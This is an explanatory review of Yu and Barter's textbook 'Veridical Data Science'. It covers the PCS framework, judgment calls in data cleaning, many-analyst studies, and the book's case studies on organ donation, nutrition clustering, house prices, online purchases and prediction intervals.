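# "Veridical Data Science" by Bin Yu and Rebecca Barter: argument, case studies and reception

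## What the book argues and where it came from

*Veridical Data Science*, by Bin Yu and Rebecca Barter, is a textbook on how to analyze data so that other people have good reason to believe the results. MIT Press published it in October 2024 as a 526-page hardback, and the whole text is free to read online. "Veridical" means truthful, or in agreement with reality. Yu and Barter use the term "veridical data science" for analysis that aims at truthful, useful answers to real-world questions and documents the human choices behind them. Yu is a professor of statistics and of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and Barter is a research assistant professor of epidemiology at the University of Utah. The bookseller Schweitzer Online recommends the book to advanced undergraduates, graduate students, scientists in other fields and working analysts. Readers don't need a strong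 mathematical background, though some calculus and linear algebra helps.

The book has three parts. In the first, Yu and Barter introduce their framework and cover practical matters such as how to organize a project on a computer. The second covers cleaning and exploring data, including ways to find groups and patterns in it. The third is about prediction, from simple line-fitting to random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The last two parts use real projects throughout, and the R and Python code for them is in an online repository, so the book itself contains hardly any code.

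### From a Berkeley course to a framework

The book's material grew out of STAT 215A, Berkeley's PhD-level course in applied statistics and machine learning, which Yu began teaching in the late 2000s. Yu and Barter write in the *Acknowledgments* that she followed David Freedman, Terry Speed, Leo Breiman and David Brillinger in teaching it. Breiman and Freedman visibly influenced the book's ideas. Breiman, who encouraged Yu to take up machine learning in the late 1990s, held that prediction was essential to developing realistic models. Freedman argued that conclusions drawn from a model are unreliable when nobody has tested its predictions against reality. The course's teaching assistants included Barter, in 2017, and Karl Kumbier, then Yu's student.

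Yu and Kumbier first published the framework in *Veridical Data Science* (2019), which proposed three principles for judging a result: predictability, computability and stability (PCS). They posted the paper that January as "Three principles of data science" and later renamed it at the suggestion of the statistician Tian Zheng. Yu presented the work to a machine learning audience in her 2019 Breiman Lecture at the NeurIPS conference, also titled *Veridical Data Science*. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in February 2020 (Institute of Mathematical Statistics, *Bin Yu builds better framework for more robust trustworthy data science*, 2020).

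The book shares the paper's title and three principles, but Yu and Kumbier wrote the paper for researchers, with formal definitions and a new version of hypothesis testing that the textbook leaves out. Yu and Barter also broadened the predictability principle. According to *Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models* (2024), the book uses it to mean reality checks in general, including checks on methods such as clustering, where there is no known right answer to predict.

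### Data, reality and a billion animals

Yu and Barter start from three realms. The first is reality. The second is the data, which only approximate reality and are a crude snapshot of what someone managed to measure at one moment. The third is the analyses and algorithms, which Yu and Barter call mental constructs because people invent them and must justify using them. A conclusion about the world has to hold up across all three. For instance, a hospital's records imperfectly reflect its patients' health, and a formula that uses them to identify patients likely to return is even further removed from the patients themselves.

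The book opens with an estimate, reported around the world in January 2020, of how many animals had died in Australia's bushfires. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *We May Never Know The Toll Fires Have Taken On Australia's Wildlife* (2020) gave the toll as 27 people dead, more than 2,000 homes destroyed, 18 million acres burned and perhaps a billion animals killed. Chris Dickman, an ecologist at the University of Sydney, had estimated the number of animals by multiplying the number of hectares burned by estimates of how many animals live on a hectare of bush. Those densities came from a 2007 report on land clearing in New South Wales. Dickman's first total, for that state alone, was 480 million. As the fires spread, he raised it to more than a billion for the whole country.

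Yu and Barter use this case to practice critical thinking before they introduce any technique. A skeptical reader could ask which animals the estimate covers, since Dickman included mammals, birds and reptiles but left out frogs, bats and insects. The reader could also ask whether densities from one state hold for forests in another more than a decade later. The most serious question is whether a fire kills every animal in its path, because the multiplication can only give the number of animals living where the fires burned. Some of those would have fled or sheltered, and others would have died later of hunger.

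A fuller study for the conservation group WWF-Australia, in which Dickman took part, put the number at nearly three billion in July 2020. It covered a larger burned area and added frogs, and reptiles made up roughly 2.5 billion of the total. The estimate had tripled within seven months, though nobody had made an arithmetic mistake. It still counted animals *affected* by the fires, while the headlines were about animals killed. In *Estimating the number of wild animals affected by Australia's 2019–20 wildfires* (2023), ecologists complained that the media's focus on deaths had made it difficult to convey a nuanced message, though they acknowledged that it may have helped to release money for wildlife.

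### Judgment calls and the limits of sampling error

Choices like Dickman's occur at every stage of a project. Yu and Barter divide the data science life cycle into six stages, which an investigation into hospital readmissions can illustrate:

1. Framing the question and collecting data. Does "readmission" mean a return within a month or within a year?
2. Cleaning the data and exploring them. What should the analyst do about a patient with no recorded weight?
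3. Looking for structure, such as groups of similar patients.
4. Making predictions or drawing inferences, here about who will come back.
5. Evaluating the results.
6. Communicating them, in this case to the doctors who decide on discharge.

Analysts don't always follow the stages in order. For example, they may return to the second stage if an odd pattern at the third reveals an error in the data cleaning.

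A judgment call is a choice between defensible options, and the readmission window is a typical example. Traditional statistical inference measures uncertainty from sampling but not the effect of such choices. For example, a confidence interval for a poll of a thousand voters expresses how much the result would vary if the pollster interviewed a different thousand. This calculation assumes that a random process produced the data. In a randomized trial the process is physical, because treatments are actually assigned by chance. Elsewhere, Yu and Kumbier argue, it is one more mental construct, which practitioners seldom try to justify even though they take the resulting error bars very seriously. Yu and Kumbier suspect that this habit is linked to the high rate of false discoveries in science.

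In the book's last chapter, *Conclusion*, Yu and Barter write that cleaning and modeling choices often contribute more uncertainty than sampling does. *Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models* makes a more cautious claim, drawn from biomedical projects, that the two "may be comparable." Even the cautious claim would mean that an ordinary confidence interval can leave out about as much uncertainty as it reflects.

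### Seventy-three teams, one hypothesis

Yu and Barter cite a social science experiment as outside evidence. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Every team received the same international survey data, with six questions about what governments should provide, such as pensions and health care. The data covered 31 countries and up to five survey years between 1985 and 2016, and came with figures on each country's number of immigrants and its yearly change. The teams first reproduced results from an earlier study, then submitted a plan for their own analysis before running it. The organizers promised everyone coauthorship whatever they found, so that nobody had a reason to seek a striking result.

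Seventy-one teams produced numerical results, from a total of 1,253 statistical models. A little over half of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. About a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 16.9% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for the two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions: 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 were that these data could not test it.

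Yu and Barter report that the teams' conclusions ranged from large negative to large positive effects. Strictly, it was the estimates that varied this much, and the extremes were rare. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that most of the results lie in a narrow band around zero, which is roughly what the earlier study had found. He added that six outcomes and several measures of immigration amount to several hypotheses, and that much of the variation arose within teams, each of which ran many models. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, put the between-team share of the variance at 11.2%. They considered this enough to matter because it was the basis for the teams' broad disagreement in their conclusions. Both points can be true, since the teams did disagree, but less than the book's summary suggests.

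The cause of the spread is harder to establish. Yu and Barter attribute it mainly to the seemingly minor judgment calls that each team made differently. In one sense this has to be right, because people who start from the same data can reach different numbers only by treating the data differently or, as the organizers allowed, adding to them. But Breznau and colleagues largely failed to find which choices were responsible. They identified 166 decisions and tested the 107 that at least three teams had made. The research design explained 2.6% of the total variance in the numerical results, the researchers' own characteristics explained at most 1.2%, and 95.2% remained unexplained. No one assigned the modeling choices at random, which would have been the direct way to isolate their effects.

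The matter is still open. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalyzed the same experiment in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* and found that teams in favor of immigration reported more positive effects than teams opposed to it. Five design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. Auspurg and Brüderl replied in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* that a coding error had in effect dropped 80 data points from four teams, and that the ideology effect was no longer statistically significant once they corrected it.

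Such disagreement among teams also occurs outside immigration research. For a project published in *Nature* in April 2026, several analysts reanalyzed the data behind each of 100 studies. Most reanalyses broadly supported the original claims, but all the analysts agreed with the original authors in only about a third of cases, as the Max Planck Society reported in *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study*.

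The unexplained 95% is awkward for Yu and Barter's method because analysts can vary only the choices they notice. The range they report therefore probably understates the range that independent teams would produce. Yu and Barter concede something similar when they write that they undoubtedly made judgment calls in the book without realizing it.

### The three principles

Predictability means that a result reappears in relevant new data, or in a stand-in for such data, and agrees with what is already known about the subject. For example, if an analyst finds warning signs of readmission in American hospitals, someone should check that they also work for European patients before a European hospital relies on them. Yu and Barter give the cautionary example of facial recognition software that developers trained mostly on pictures of light-skinned people. It was much less accurate for people with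 darker skin, and testing it on faces like those of its future users could have revealed the problem in time.

Analysts seldom have future data to test their algorithms on, so they hold back part of the data they have. They fit each candidate algorithm on the training set, usually the largest portion. An algorithm can do well there by memorizing quirks of those cases, so the analysts compare the candidates on a second portion, the validation set, and keep the ones that predict best. Their scores may be partly luck and so overstate how well they predict. The analysts therefore leave a third portion, the test set, untouched until one final check.

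The value of this check depends on how the data are split. If analysts divide the American patients at random, a good score shows that the result holds for similar patients in the same hospitals, but not that it holds for patients in Europe. Analysts can make the test more demanding by holding back cases that resemble the intended use, such as a more varied set of faces, but Yu and Barter accept that data from the original source cannot replace external validation.

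Computability requires that people can run the analysis and its checks with the computing power they have. Yu and Kumbier's example is a biologist who wants to know which combinations of factors regulate a gene. With 1,000 candidate factors, there are about 166 million combinations of three and far more of four, so an exhaustive search soon becomes impractical. The biologist has to narrow the search and should record how and why. Computability also matters for the other two principles, because testing a result means running the analysis many times.

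A result is stable if it does not change dramatically when someone makes a reasonable change to the data, the cleaning choices or the algorithm. Yu and Barter call such a deliberate change a perturbation. If age is the strongest predictor of readmission when the analyst fills in missing patient weights with the average, but drops to tenth when the analyst leaves those patients out, the finding about age is unstable.

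Yu and Kumbier formalize the idea. T(D, λ) is the result that an analyst gets from a version D of the data and an algorithm λ. The analyst first discards every algorithm whose prediction error exceeds some threshold, on the principle that results from a model that predicts badly should not count. The analyst then computes T for each remaining algorithm on each version of the data, which gives many results where a conventional analysis gives one, and summarizes them, for example by their 10th and 90th percentiles. The width of that range can matter more than its center. For example, a forecast that an investment will return 10% is much less certain if similar investments returned anything from a loss of 20% to a gain of 40% than if they returned between 8% and 12%.

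This leaves open who decides which changes are reasonable. Yu and Kumbier admit that the choice is subjective and that the trustworthiness of the results depends on it. They argue that traditional inference also depends on a judgment, the choice of a probability model, which analysts often don't justify. They want analysts to record and justify each perturbation so that others can object. This makes a weak stability check easier to spot but does not prevent one. An analyst who tries only minor changes will still get a reassuringly narrow range of results, and readers need to know the subject to notice which alternatives are missing.

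## Cleaning and exploring data: the organ donation and nutrition projects

Yu and Barter estimate that cleaning often takes 50 to 80 percent of the time spent on a data project. They teach it in the fourth chapter, *Data Preparation*, by taking the role of a journalist who wants to know which countries have the highest organ donation rates and where rates are rising. The data come from the Global Observatory on Donation and Transplantation, a collaboration between the World Health Organization and Spain's national transplant organization, which emails a survey to national contacts every year. The version in the book has 24 variables for 194 countries and ends in 2017.

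Yu and Barter separate cleaning, which makes the data unambiguous, from preprocessing, which adapts clean data to a particular algorithm. Many algorithms can't handle blanks, for instance, so filling them in is preprocessing, and a clean dataset may still contain missing values. The cleaning procedure has four steps:

1. Learn what each variable means and how people collected it, from the documentation and, if possible, from the collectors themselves.
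2. Load the data and check that the table has the expected size.
3. Examine the data for problems and write down a remedy for each.
4. Write code that applies the remedies to a copy and leaves the raw file alone.

Analysts who hold back a validation set use the training data to decide how to clean the data, then make the same changes to the rest. If they drop three columns because more than half of the training values are missing, they also drop those columns from the validation set, even if the columns are complete there.

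The organ donation data failed the size check. According to the documentation, the survey began in 2007, so 194 countries over 11 years should give 2,134 rows, but there were 3,165. The records turned out to go back to 2000, but 18 years of data should give 3,492 rows, so there were now too few. Yu and Barter found out why at the third step. Every country has a row for each year up to 2014, but some are missing after that, which they trace to a change in how missing values were reported. They did not find out where the figures from before 2007 came from.

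### Six traits of messy data

The absent rows are an example of incomplete data, one of six common traits that Yu and Barter tell analysts to look for. They are easy to overlook because a count of blank cells doesn't include rows that don't exist. Even after filling in every blank, anyone adding up the world's donors would leave those countries out. The fix is to add the 327 rows and mark their values as missing.

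The data also has invalid or inconsistent values. The population column runs from 0 to about 1,394. A comparison with outside figures showed that the unit is millions, so Yu and Barter multiply the values by a million. The Cook Islands' population, recorded as 0.0, remains zero after the conversion.

Missing values can also be recorded as codes such as 999 or "unknown." Yu and Barter found no such codes, but many values were blank. Almost 60 percent of the totals for deceased donors are missing, and 79 countries never report one. The column names were also messy, so they renamed "TOTAL Actual DD" to "total_deceased_donors." The last two traits, an awkward table layout and variables stored as the wrong type, caused no problems in this dataset.

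### A function that takes the choices as settings

Some of the remedies are judgment calls, such as whether to keep or delete the unexplained figures from 2000 to 2006. Yu and Barter keep them by default, but they write a function, a reusable piece of code, that takes the raw data and a setting for each judgment call and returns a prepared dataset. One setting controls whether to remove the years before 2007, and another selects the method for filling in missing donor counts. With two options each, these settings produce four versions of the data, and the analyst can run the same analysis on all four. For the housing project later in the book, Yu and Barter produce 336 versions this way.

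The settings also record the analyst's choices, since a reader of the code can see that alternatives existed. Some settings matter less than others. One in Yu and Barter's example function leaves population in millions, which is a choice of unit and doesn't help the analyst assess stability.

The judgment call about how to fill in missing counts can matter a lot. Peru reported 29 donors in 2004 and 22 in 2005, then nothing for four years, then 94 in 2010. Yu and Barter reject filling the gap with zero as implausible, and with the average of all countries as irrelevant to Peru. They also reject Peru's own average, 74, because its counts were rising, although they rose only until 2011 and then fell from 127 to 52 by 2017. Of the two remaining options, repeating the last reported count puts 22 donors in each blank year, while averaging the counts on either side of the gap puts in 58. The four-year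 total is 88 donors with the first method and 232 with the second.

Yu and Barter fill in zero for the 79 countries that never reported a count, though they admit this can't be right for all of them. They prefer this to dropping the countries, because those that don't report are probably the ones without an organized transplant system. Dropping them would limit the results to countries with good systems.

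In the next chapter, *Exploratory Data Analysis*, Yu and Barter show how this choice affects the results. With the blanks filled in, the mean for 2017 is 4.7 donors per million people and the median is zero. With the blanks left out, the mean is 13.4 and the median 13.6. Yu and Barter point out that the two approaches may not be equally justifiable and ask readers which is closer to reality. The higher figures describe only the countries that reported, while the lower ones count missing reports as zero donors. Yet the sentence they suggest for the general public gives 4.7 as the average across all countries without mentioning that it depends on those zeros, as the book's own standards would require.

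### Spain's lead and Croatia's rise

The choice does not change the main finding, that Spain has the world's highest donation rate. Spain had 47.0 donors per million people in 2017, and Portugal was second with 34.1. The United States had by far the most donors, 10,286, but only 31.7 per million.

Analysts normally test a finding's predictability by holding back some data. Yu and Barter decided in advance not to do this, because they wanted to describe every country in every year. They planned instead to compare their findings with the published literature, and they found several articles praising Spain's record. These articles seem to rely on the same database, so agreement with them suggests that Yu and Barter did not garble the data, but it doesn't show that the data are correct. They also repeated the analysis with figures for 2016, but this check has the same limitation. They acknowledge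 that a separate source would be better evidence. Spain's role in compiling the database is another reason to want one.

The stability checks are more thorough. Since every country is in the data, there is no sampling error to measure, but the counts could be wrong. Yu and Barter added random noise to 30 percent of them, scaled to how much each country's count varies, and repeated this four times. Spain came first every time, as it did under each method of filling in blanks, with different rules for which countries to show, and in a heatmap as well as a line chart. Adding random noise doesn't test what happens if a country consistently counts donors differently from the others, but it would take a large error to erase Spain's lead of 13 donors per million.

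Yu and Barter give less scrutiny to the journalist's other question, where rates are rising. They highlight Croatia, which reached 33.3 donors per million after rising rapidly since the early 2000s. Part of that rise falls in the years before the survey supposedly began. They warn readers about those years, and their function has an option to remove them, but the chapter's checks cover only Spain.

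### Summarizing and grouping 8,690 foods

The nutrition project has a second dataset, which the donation project lacked. Yu and Barter imagine an app that gives people a simple summary of what is in their meals. They develop it on a US Department of Agriculture database that lists 57 nutrients for 8,690 foods, and test it on the department's older Legacy dataset, which covers the same nutrients for 7,793 foods.

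The first task, in *Principal Component Analysis*, is to reduce the list of nutrients. The technique replaces several variables with a weighted sum, with the weights set so that the sum varies as much as possible from food to food. Applying it to all 57 nutrients at once did not produce distinct summaries such as "vitamins" or "fats," so Yu and Barter grouped the nutrients by hand and summarized each group separately. For the major minerals, a single sum captured 67.9 percent of the variation in the data, and 97.2 percent after they took logarithms of the measurements. They chose the logarithmic version partly for that reason.

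The second figure is less impressive than it looks. Yu and Barter measure variation from zero instead of from the average, because zero is a meaningful amount of a nutrient. On the logarithmic scale, the mineral scores of the 15 foods they list all lie between 7.0 and 11.7. Much of the measured variation is therefore the distance from zero that all the foods share, which doesn't help to tell them apart.

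The weights barely changed when Yu and Barter resampled the foods and added noise based on the 20 percent error that US rules allow on food labels. The weights changed noticeably more when Yu and Barter prepared the data differently, varying whether they took logarithms or subtracted the averages.

The second task is to sort the foods for the app. Clustering groups items that resemble one another more than they resemble items in other groups. In *Clustering*, Yu and Barter settle on 30 groups using K-means, which starts from random points and improves the groups step by step. They then assign each Legacy food to the nearest group, and judge that 25 of the groups kept their theme, such as fish or alcohol. The silhouette score, which approaches 1 when groups are compact and well separated, was 0.179 for the Legacy foods and 0.142 for the original ones. The groups therefore carry over to the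 second dataset, but they overlap heavily in both. The test is also not fully independent. Low-fat Greek yogurt has identical values in both datasets for all seven nutrients that Yu and Barter compare, which suggests that some entries have a common origin.

To test stability, they compared the original groups with new ones using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

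| Change | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| New random starting points | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Resampled foods with added noise | 0.51 to 0.67 |
| A different algorithm (hierarchical clustering) | 0.29 |

Yu and Barter call the groups moderately stable, which is generous for the last row. The first row shows that rerunning the same algorithm on the same data changed the groups about as much as altering the data did.

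One stability check failed because, without logarithms, about half of the foods landed in a single group. Yu and Barter then concluded that leaving out the logarithms was not a reasonable alternative. They are probably right for an app, where such a large group is useless. But if analysts can rule out an alternative after seeing that it changes the result, they can pass any stability check. Readers can judge this decision only because Yu and Barter reported the failure.

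### Nineteen versions of one medical dataset

In both projects, the same two people chose all the alternatives. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (Rewolinski and Yu, 2025) examines what happens when many people clean the same data separately. The data cover more than 43,000 children who came to American emergency departments with head injuries. Doctors want to find the few with serious brain injuries without scanning everyone, because roughly one in 313 head CT scans of children is estimated to cause cancer.

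Students in Yu's graduate course at Berkeley cleaned the data in spring 2025, using the same documentation and advice from a pediatric emergency doctor. Nineteen of the 57 students let Rewolinski and Yu use their versions. The records contained missing values and contradictions, such as coma scores that did not equal the sum of their parts, and the students handled these problems very differently. Some dropped nearly a third of the patients, and others kept fewer than a fifth of the variables.

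Rewolinski and Yu then applied one published rule for ordering scans to all 19 versions. The rule uses only a few symptoms, which every student had kept. Its false negative rate, a measure of how often it misses a serious injury, ranged from 0.05 to 0.38 percent. For comparison, they drew 100 random resamples of each student's data, the usual way to imitate sampling error. The rates varied more between students than between resamples of any one student's data, though a few outliers contributed to this.

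In a second test they fitted a new model to each version, so that the students' choice of variables could also matter. This time they compared the spread of the middle half of the rates, which outliers hardly affect. This spread was wider between students than between resamples for 14 of the 19 versions.

These results support the cautious form of Yu's argument, that cleaning can add about as much uncertainty as sampling does. They don't isolate the effect of cleaning perfectly, because a student who drops patients also changes which children the rule is tested on, and part of the range reflects that change. Some of the students' choices may also have been mistakes, which experienced analysts would not count as reasonable alternatives.

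### Whether cleaning can be automated

Yu and Barter write in *Data Preparation* that cleaning is "extremely hard to automate." They argue that an automated system won't detect that 99 means "declined to answer" in a particular medical survey, or that "fair" is worse than "typical" in a set of house ratings. One of the chapter's exercises makes clear that by automation they mean a single set of cleaning tasks that would suit every dataset. Their argument still holds against a fixed routine of that kind.

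Language models work differently, because they can read the documentation and write new code for each dataset. The documentation for the head injury data explains that 92 means "not applicable," so a model that has the documentation can handle that value correctly. Rewolinski and Yu already recommend using language models to draft the code that produces several cleaned versions of a dataset, as long as the analyst verifies it. They also suggest checking the stability of a model's answer by rewording the question and putting it to several models. They advise against letting a model build a whole prediction pipeline at once or draw conclusions from charts, and they expect their specific advice to become outdated within a few years.

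*TabClean* (2026) goes further, describing a system in which language models diagnose the problems in a table, write a reusable program to fix them and review the result. The evaluation compares the system with older methods and other cleaners built on language models, using six datasets on subjects including health care, aviation and tax records. The survey *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (January 2026) warns that cleaning agents lack effective safeguards against accumulating errors and "hallucinated cleaning," in which a model makes unfounded corrections. It also reports that large tables are difficult to clean because they exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once.

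Yu and Barter's claim is therefore out of date for much of the work of cleaning, but less so for the judgment calls. The *TabClean* evaluation scores each cell as right or wrong, which requires a known correct answer, and there is none for Peru's missing years. A model or a person could propose 22 or 58 donors, but neither could tell from the table which is closer to the truth. Someone would have to ask in Peru, and Yu and Barter had no contact with the people who collected the data.

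Automation could make Yu and Barter's method more practical for choices like this, because a model can write the code for dozens of defensible versions with little effort. But they value cleaning partly because it teaches people what their data can and can't support, and they warn that analysts who hand the work to someone else may never learn this. They discovered the missing countries only because they had counted the rows and wondered why the number was wrong.

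## Predicting house prices and online purchases

Once analysts have a cleaning function, they can train a prediction algorithm on every version of the data it produces and see which judgment calls matter. Yu and Barter do this with a dataset of 2,930 homes that sold in Ames, Iowa, between 2006 and 2010. It comes from the city assessor's office and lists about 80 features of each home, such as living area and neighborhood. In *Continuous Responses and Least Squares*, they write that the aim is to predict the prices of Ames homes for sale in 2011.

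Yu and Barter's simplest algorithms add up a contribution from each feature. With living area as the only feature, one such formula is $13,408 plus $109 per square foot, which gives $231,408 for a home of 2,000 square feet. Least squares chooses the numbers that minimize the average squared error on the training homes. Least absolute deviation (LAD) minimizes the average absolute error instead, so a few badly mispredicted homes have less influence. *Extending the Least Squares Algorithm* covers lasso and ridge, variants of least squares that keep the contributions small to make the predictions more stable.

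The random forest averages the predictions of about 500 trees instead of using such a formula. Each tree sorts homes into groups by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the living area is below 1,428 square feet, and predicts a home's price as the average price of the training homes in its group.

### How the cleaning changed the winner

In *Decision Trees and the Random Forest Algorithm*, Yu and Barter train the algorithms on one default version of the data. The random forest has the lowest root-mean-squared error on the validation data, $19,735, compared with $23,267 for least squares and $38,881 for a single tree. This measure gives extra weight to large errors. An analyst following the usual machine learning routine would stop here and choose the random forest.

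Yu and Barter go on to vary seven judgment calls in *Producing the Final Prediction Results*.

| Judgment call | Options | Choice in the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Format of ordered categories | Numbers, yes/no columns or simplified yes/no columns | Yes/no columns |
| Number of neighborhoods to keep separate | 10 or 20 | 20 |
| Simplify porch, bathroom and other variables | Yes or no | No |
| Fill in missing categories | Most common value or "other" | Most common value |
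| Share of identical values above which to drop a column | 65%, 80% or 95% | 95% |
| Form of the price to predict | Unchanged, logarithm or square root | Square root |
| Drop features whose correlation with price is below 0.5 | Yes or no | No |

The options multiply to 432 combinations, but some lead to identical data, which leaves 336 distinct datasets. None of the options removes any homes, so Yu and Barter can score every version on the same ones. They call one algorithm trained on one cleaned version a predictive fit. Five algorithms and 336 datasets make 1,680 fits. (The chapter also gives a total of 2,016 and mentions six algorithms, but names only five.)

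Six of the ten best fits use LAD, including the best one, which has a validation error of $16,738. The other four use least squares or lasso, and none is a random forest. All ten predict the square root or the logarithm of the price, which the default version did not. Transforming the price probably helps because a formula for the price itself adds the same number of dollars for an extra bathroom in any home, while a formula for the square root adds more to a home that is already expensive. The transformation matters less for a random forest because its trees can treat large and small homes separately.

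The result is a good reason to try alternatives, since the default data would have led an analyst to a different algorithm. It also depends heavily on one row of the table. If Yu and Barter had not thought of transforming the price, these ten fits would not exist, and the forest might still have ranked first.

The forest's predictions are more stable. Yu and Barter retrained each algorithm on 100 perturbed versions of the training data, mainly to imitate sampling error, and on all 336 cleaned versions. They then measured how much the predictions for each validation home varied. The table shows the average standard deviation.

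| Algorithm | Perturbed samples | Different cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | $3,970 | $4,901 |
| Least squares | $5,827 | $9,330 |
| Single decision tree | $19,449 | $11,875 |

Cleaning contributed more uncertainty than sampling for the forest and least squares, but less for the single tree. Yu and Barter conclude that traditional methods, which consider only sampling, "dramatically underestimate" the uncertainty. The figures show that cleaning is too large a source to ignore, but its size depends on how drastic the cleaning options are. This comparison includes cleaned versions of the data that give poor predictions and that Yu and Barter would later discard.

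Different algorithms also do best on the two tests, and the PCS framework has no rule for weighing accuracy against stability. Yu and Barter choose by accuracy here, though they allow analysts to put other considerations first, such as how easy a fit is to interpret.

### One fit or an average of many

Yu and Barter describe three ways to turn a large set of fits into a final prediction. All three begin with predictability screening, which discards the fits that do poorly on the validation set. If no fit is good enough for the problem, Yu and Barter advise against using any.

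The simplest approach is to keep only the fit with the best validation score. The winning LAD fit had an error of $18,164 on the test set, 8.5 percent higher than its error on the validation set. Yu and Barter expected an increase. The best of 1,680 validation scores was probably due in part to luck, and the test homes may also have been harder to predict.

The test score gives a fair estimate of how well the LAD fit predicts, but it can't confirm that LAD beats the forest, because the chapter has no test score for any forest. The only evidence for that ranking comes from the validation set that Yu and Barter used to pick the winner. They don't report the best forest's validation error, but it must be at least $17,445, the error of the tenth-best fit, so the forest trails LAD by at least $707. The LAD fit's own error rose by twice that much from the validation set to the test set. Yu and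 Barter could easily have added a test score for the forest, which would have done no harm as long as nobody used it to revise the choice.

The second way, called an ensemble, is to average the predictions of several fits. Yu and Barter averaged the best 10 percent, or 168 fits, and got a test error of $18,441, slightly worse than the single fit's. Averaging helps most when the fits make different mistakes. The ten best fits are all linear formulas with nearly the same judgment calls, and if the other 158 resemble them, they probably mispredict the prices of the same homes.

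### Online shoppers

In the online shopping project, the algorithms predict whether a visit to a store's website will end in a purchase. In the training data, 16.1 percent of visits did. Yu and Barter vary four judgment calls with two options each, which gives 16 versions of the cleaned data. One call is whether to remove visits that might come from bots, which they define "fairly arbitrarily" as visits with more than 400 pages or more than 12 hours on a product page. They fit three algorithms (least squares, logistic regression and random forests) to each version, for a total of 48 fits.

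Yu and Barter rank the fits by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a fit gives a higher score to a randomly chosen visit with a purchase than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 16 forests take the top 16 places, and the ten best have validation AUCs between 0.936 and 0.938. On the default data, the forest scores 0.935 and logistic regression 0.898, so using only that data would have led to the same choice of algorithm.

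The cleaning choices hardly matter for these data, so a team that disagrees about how to treat suspected bots doesn't need to settle the question for this purpose. The result also shows that the Ames reversal is not a general rule. The check is worth running because an analyst can't tell in advance whether the cleaning choices will matter.

In the final results, the best single forest had a test AUC of 0.924, and the ensemble of all 16 forests had 0.858. Yu and Barter describe the ensemble as slightly worse, but the two figures are not comparable because the ensemble's votes discard most of the information that AUC measures. The single forest gives each visit a probability, so it can rank a visit at 95 percent above one at 17 percent. In the ensemble, each forest votes "purchase" whenever its probability exceeds 16.1 percent, and the visit's score is the share of votes for a purchase. Both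 visits could get all 16 votes and tie.

The other test results confirm this. The ensemble correctly identified 85.4 percent of the purchases and 82.6 percent of the other visits, compared with 84.8 and 82.7 percent for the single forest. When a method gives only a yes or no, its AUC is the average of these two rates. Calculated this way for both methods, the AUC is almost the same, at 0.840 for the ensemble and 0.838 for the single forest.

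Yu and Barter use votes because probabilities from different algorithms don't mean the same thing. But every member of this ensemble is a random forest, so that reason doesn't apply, and averaging the 16 probabilities would have avoided the problem.

### From one price to a range

Whenever the prediction is a number, Yu and Barter prefer the third way, a prediction perturbation interval (PPI). A seller would get a range of expected prices for a home, with a wider range meaning a less certain prediction.

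To build the intervals for Ames, Yu and Barter took the 168 fits that had passed the screening and retrained each on 10 bootstrap samples, which are random draws from the training homes in which some homes appear more than once and others not at all. This gave 1,680 new fits, and so 1,680 predictions for every home. The spread of these predictions reflects the sampling, the cleaning choices and the choice of algorithm. Yu and Barter note that 100 bootstrap samples is the traditional minimum, but that would have required 16,800 fits, too many for most laptops.

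The uncalibrated interval runs from the 5th percentile of the predictions, q05, to the 95th, q95. If the fits captured every source of uncertainty, about 90 percent of these intervals would contain the true price. That share is the coverage, and in practice it is usually too low. Yu and Barter therefore stretch every interval around its median by the same factor, γ:

[median − γ × (median − q05), median + γ × (q95 − median)]

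In the book's small example, a case has a q05 of 88.2, a median of 91.5 and a q95 of 94.9. With γ = 1.23, the lower end of the interval moves to 91.5 − 1.23 × 3.3 = 87.4 and the upper end to 91.5 + 1.23 × 3.4 = 95.7.

For Ames, the uncalibrated intervals covered only 60.8 percent of the validation homes. Yu and Barter tried different values of the factor γ until coverage reached 90 percent, at γ = 2.04. With the same value, the intervals covered 88 percent of the test homes.

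The 90 percent coverage is not impressive in itself, because an analyst can reach it with almost any set of intervals by widening them enough. The 88 percent coverage on the test homes is better evidence, since nobody adjusted the intervals to fit those homes. But it is an average, and coverage could be much lower for an unusual group of homes.

The most revealing figure is 60.8 percent, the share of actual prices that fell within the intervals produced by seven judgment calls, five algorithms and repeated resampling. Yu and Barter acknowledge that perturbations rarely capture all the uncertainty, and here they had to double the width of the intervals to account for the rest.

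### Later work on the intervals

*PCS-UQ* (Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which Yu and Barter coauthored, revised the method. The version posted in May 2025 screens whole algorithms, keeps up to three and retrains them on 1,000 bootstrap samples. It also changes the calibration by using the cases that each bootstrap sample leaves out by chance. Models fitted without a given case provide an out-of-sample prediction for it, so analysts can use all the data for both training and calibration. This made the intervals about 5 percent shorter.

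The main competitor to PCS intervals is conformal prediction. In its basic form, it trains a model on part of the data, measures the model's errors on the rest, and widens every prediction into an interval large enough to cover the desired share of those cases. Agarwal and colleagues compared the methods on 17 datasets of 768 to 53,940 cases, on subjects such as concrete strength and Miami home prices. Every method reached the 90 percent coverage target, and the PCS intervals were about 20 percent shorter on average. The comparison favored the conformal methods in one respect, because they used whichever algorithms gave the shortest intervals.

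Basic conformal prediction adds the same amount to every interval, while the PCS method widens an interval more when the fits disagree more. In the Miami data, the basic method fell short of the coverage target when the researchers looked at smaller and larger homes separately, but the PCS intervals did not.

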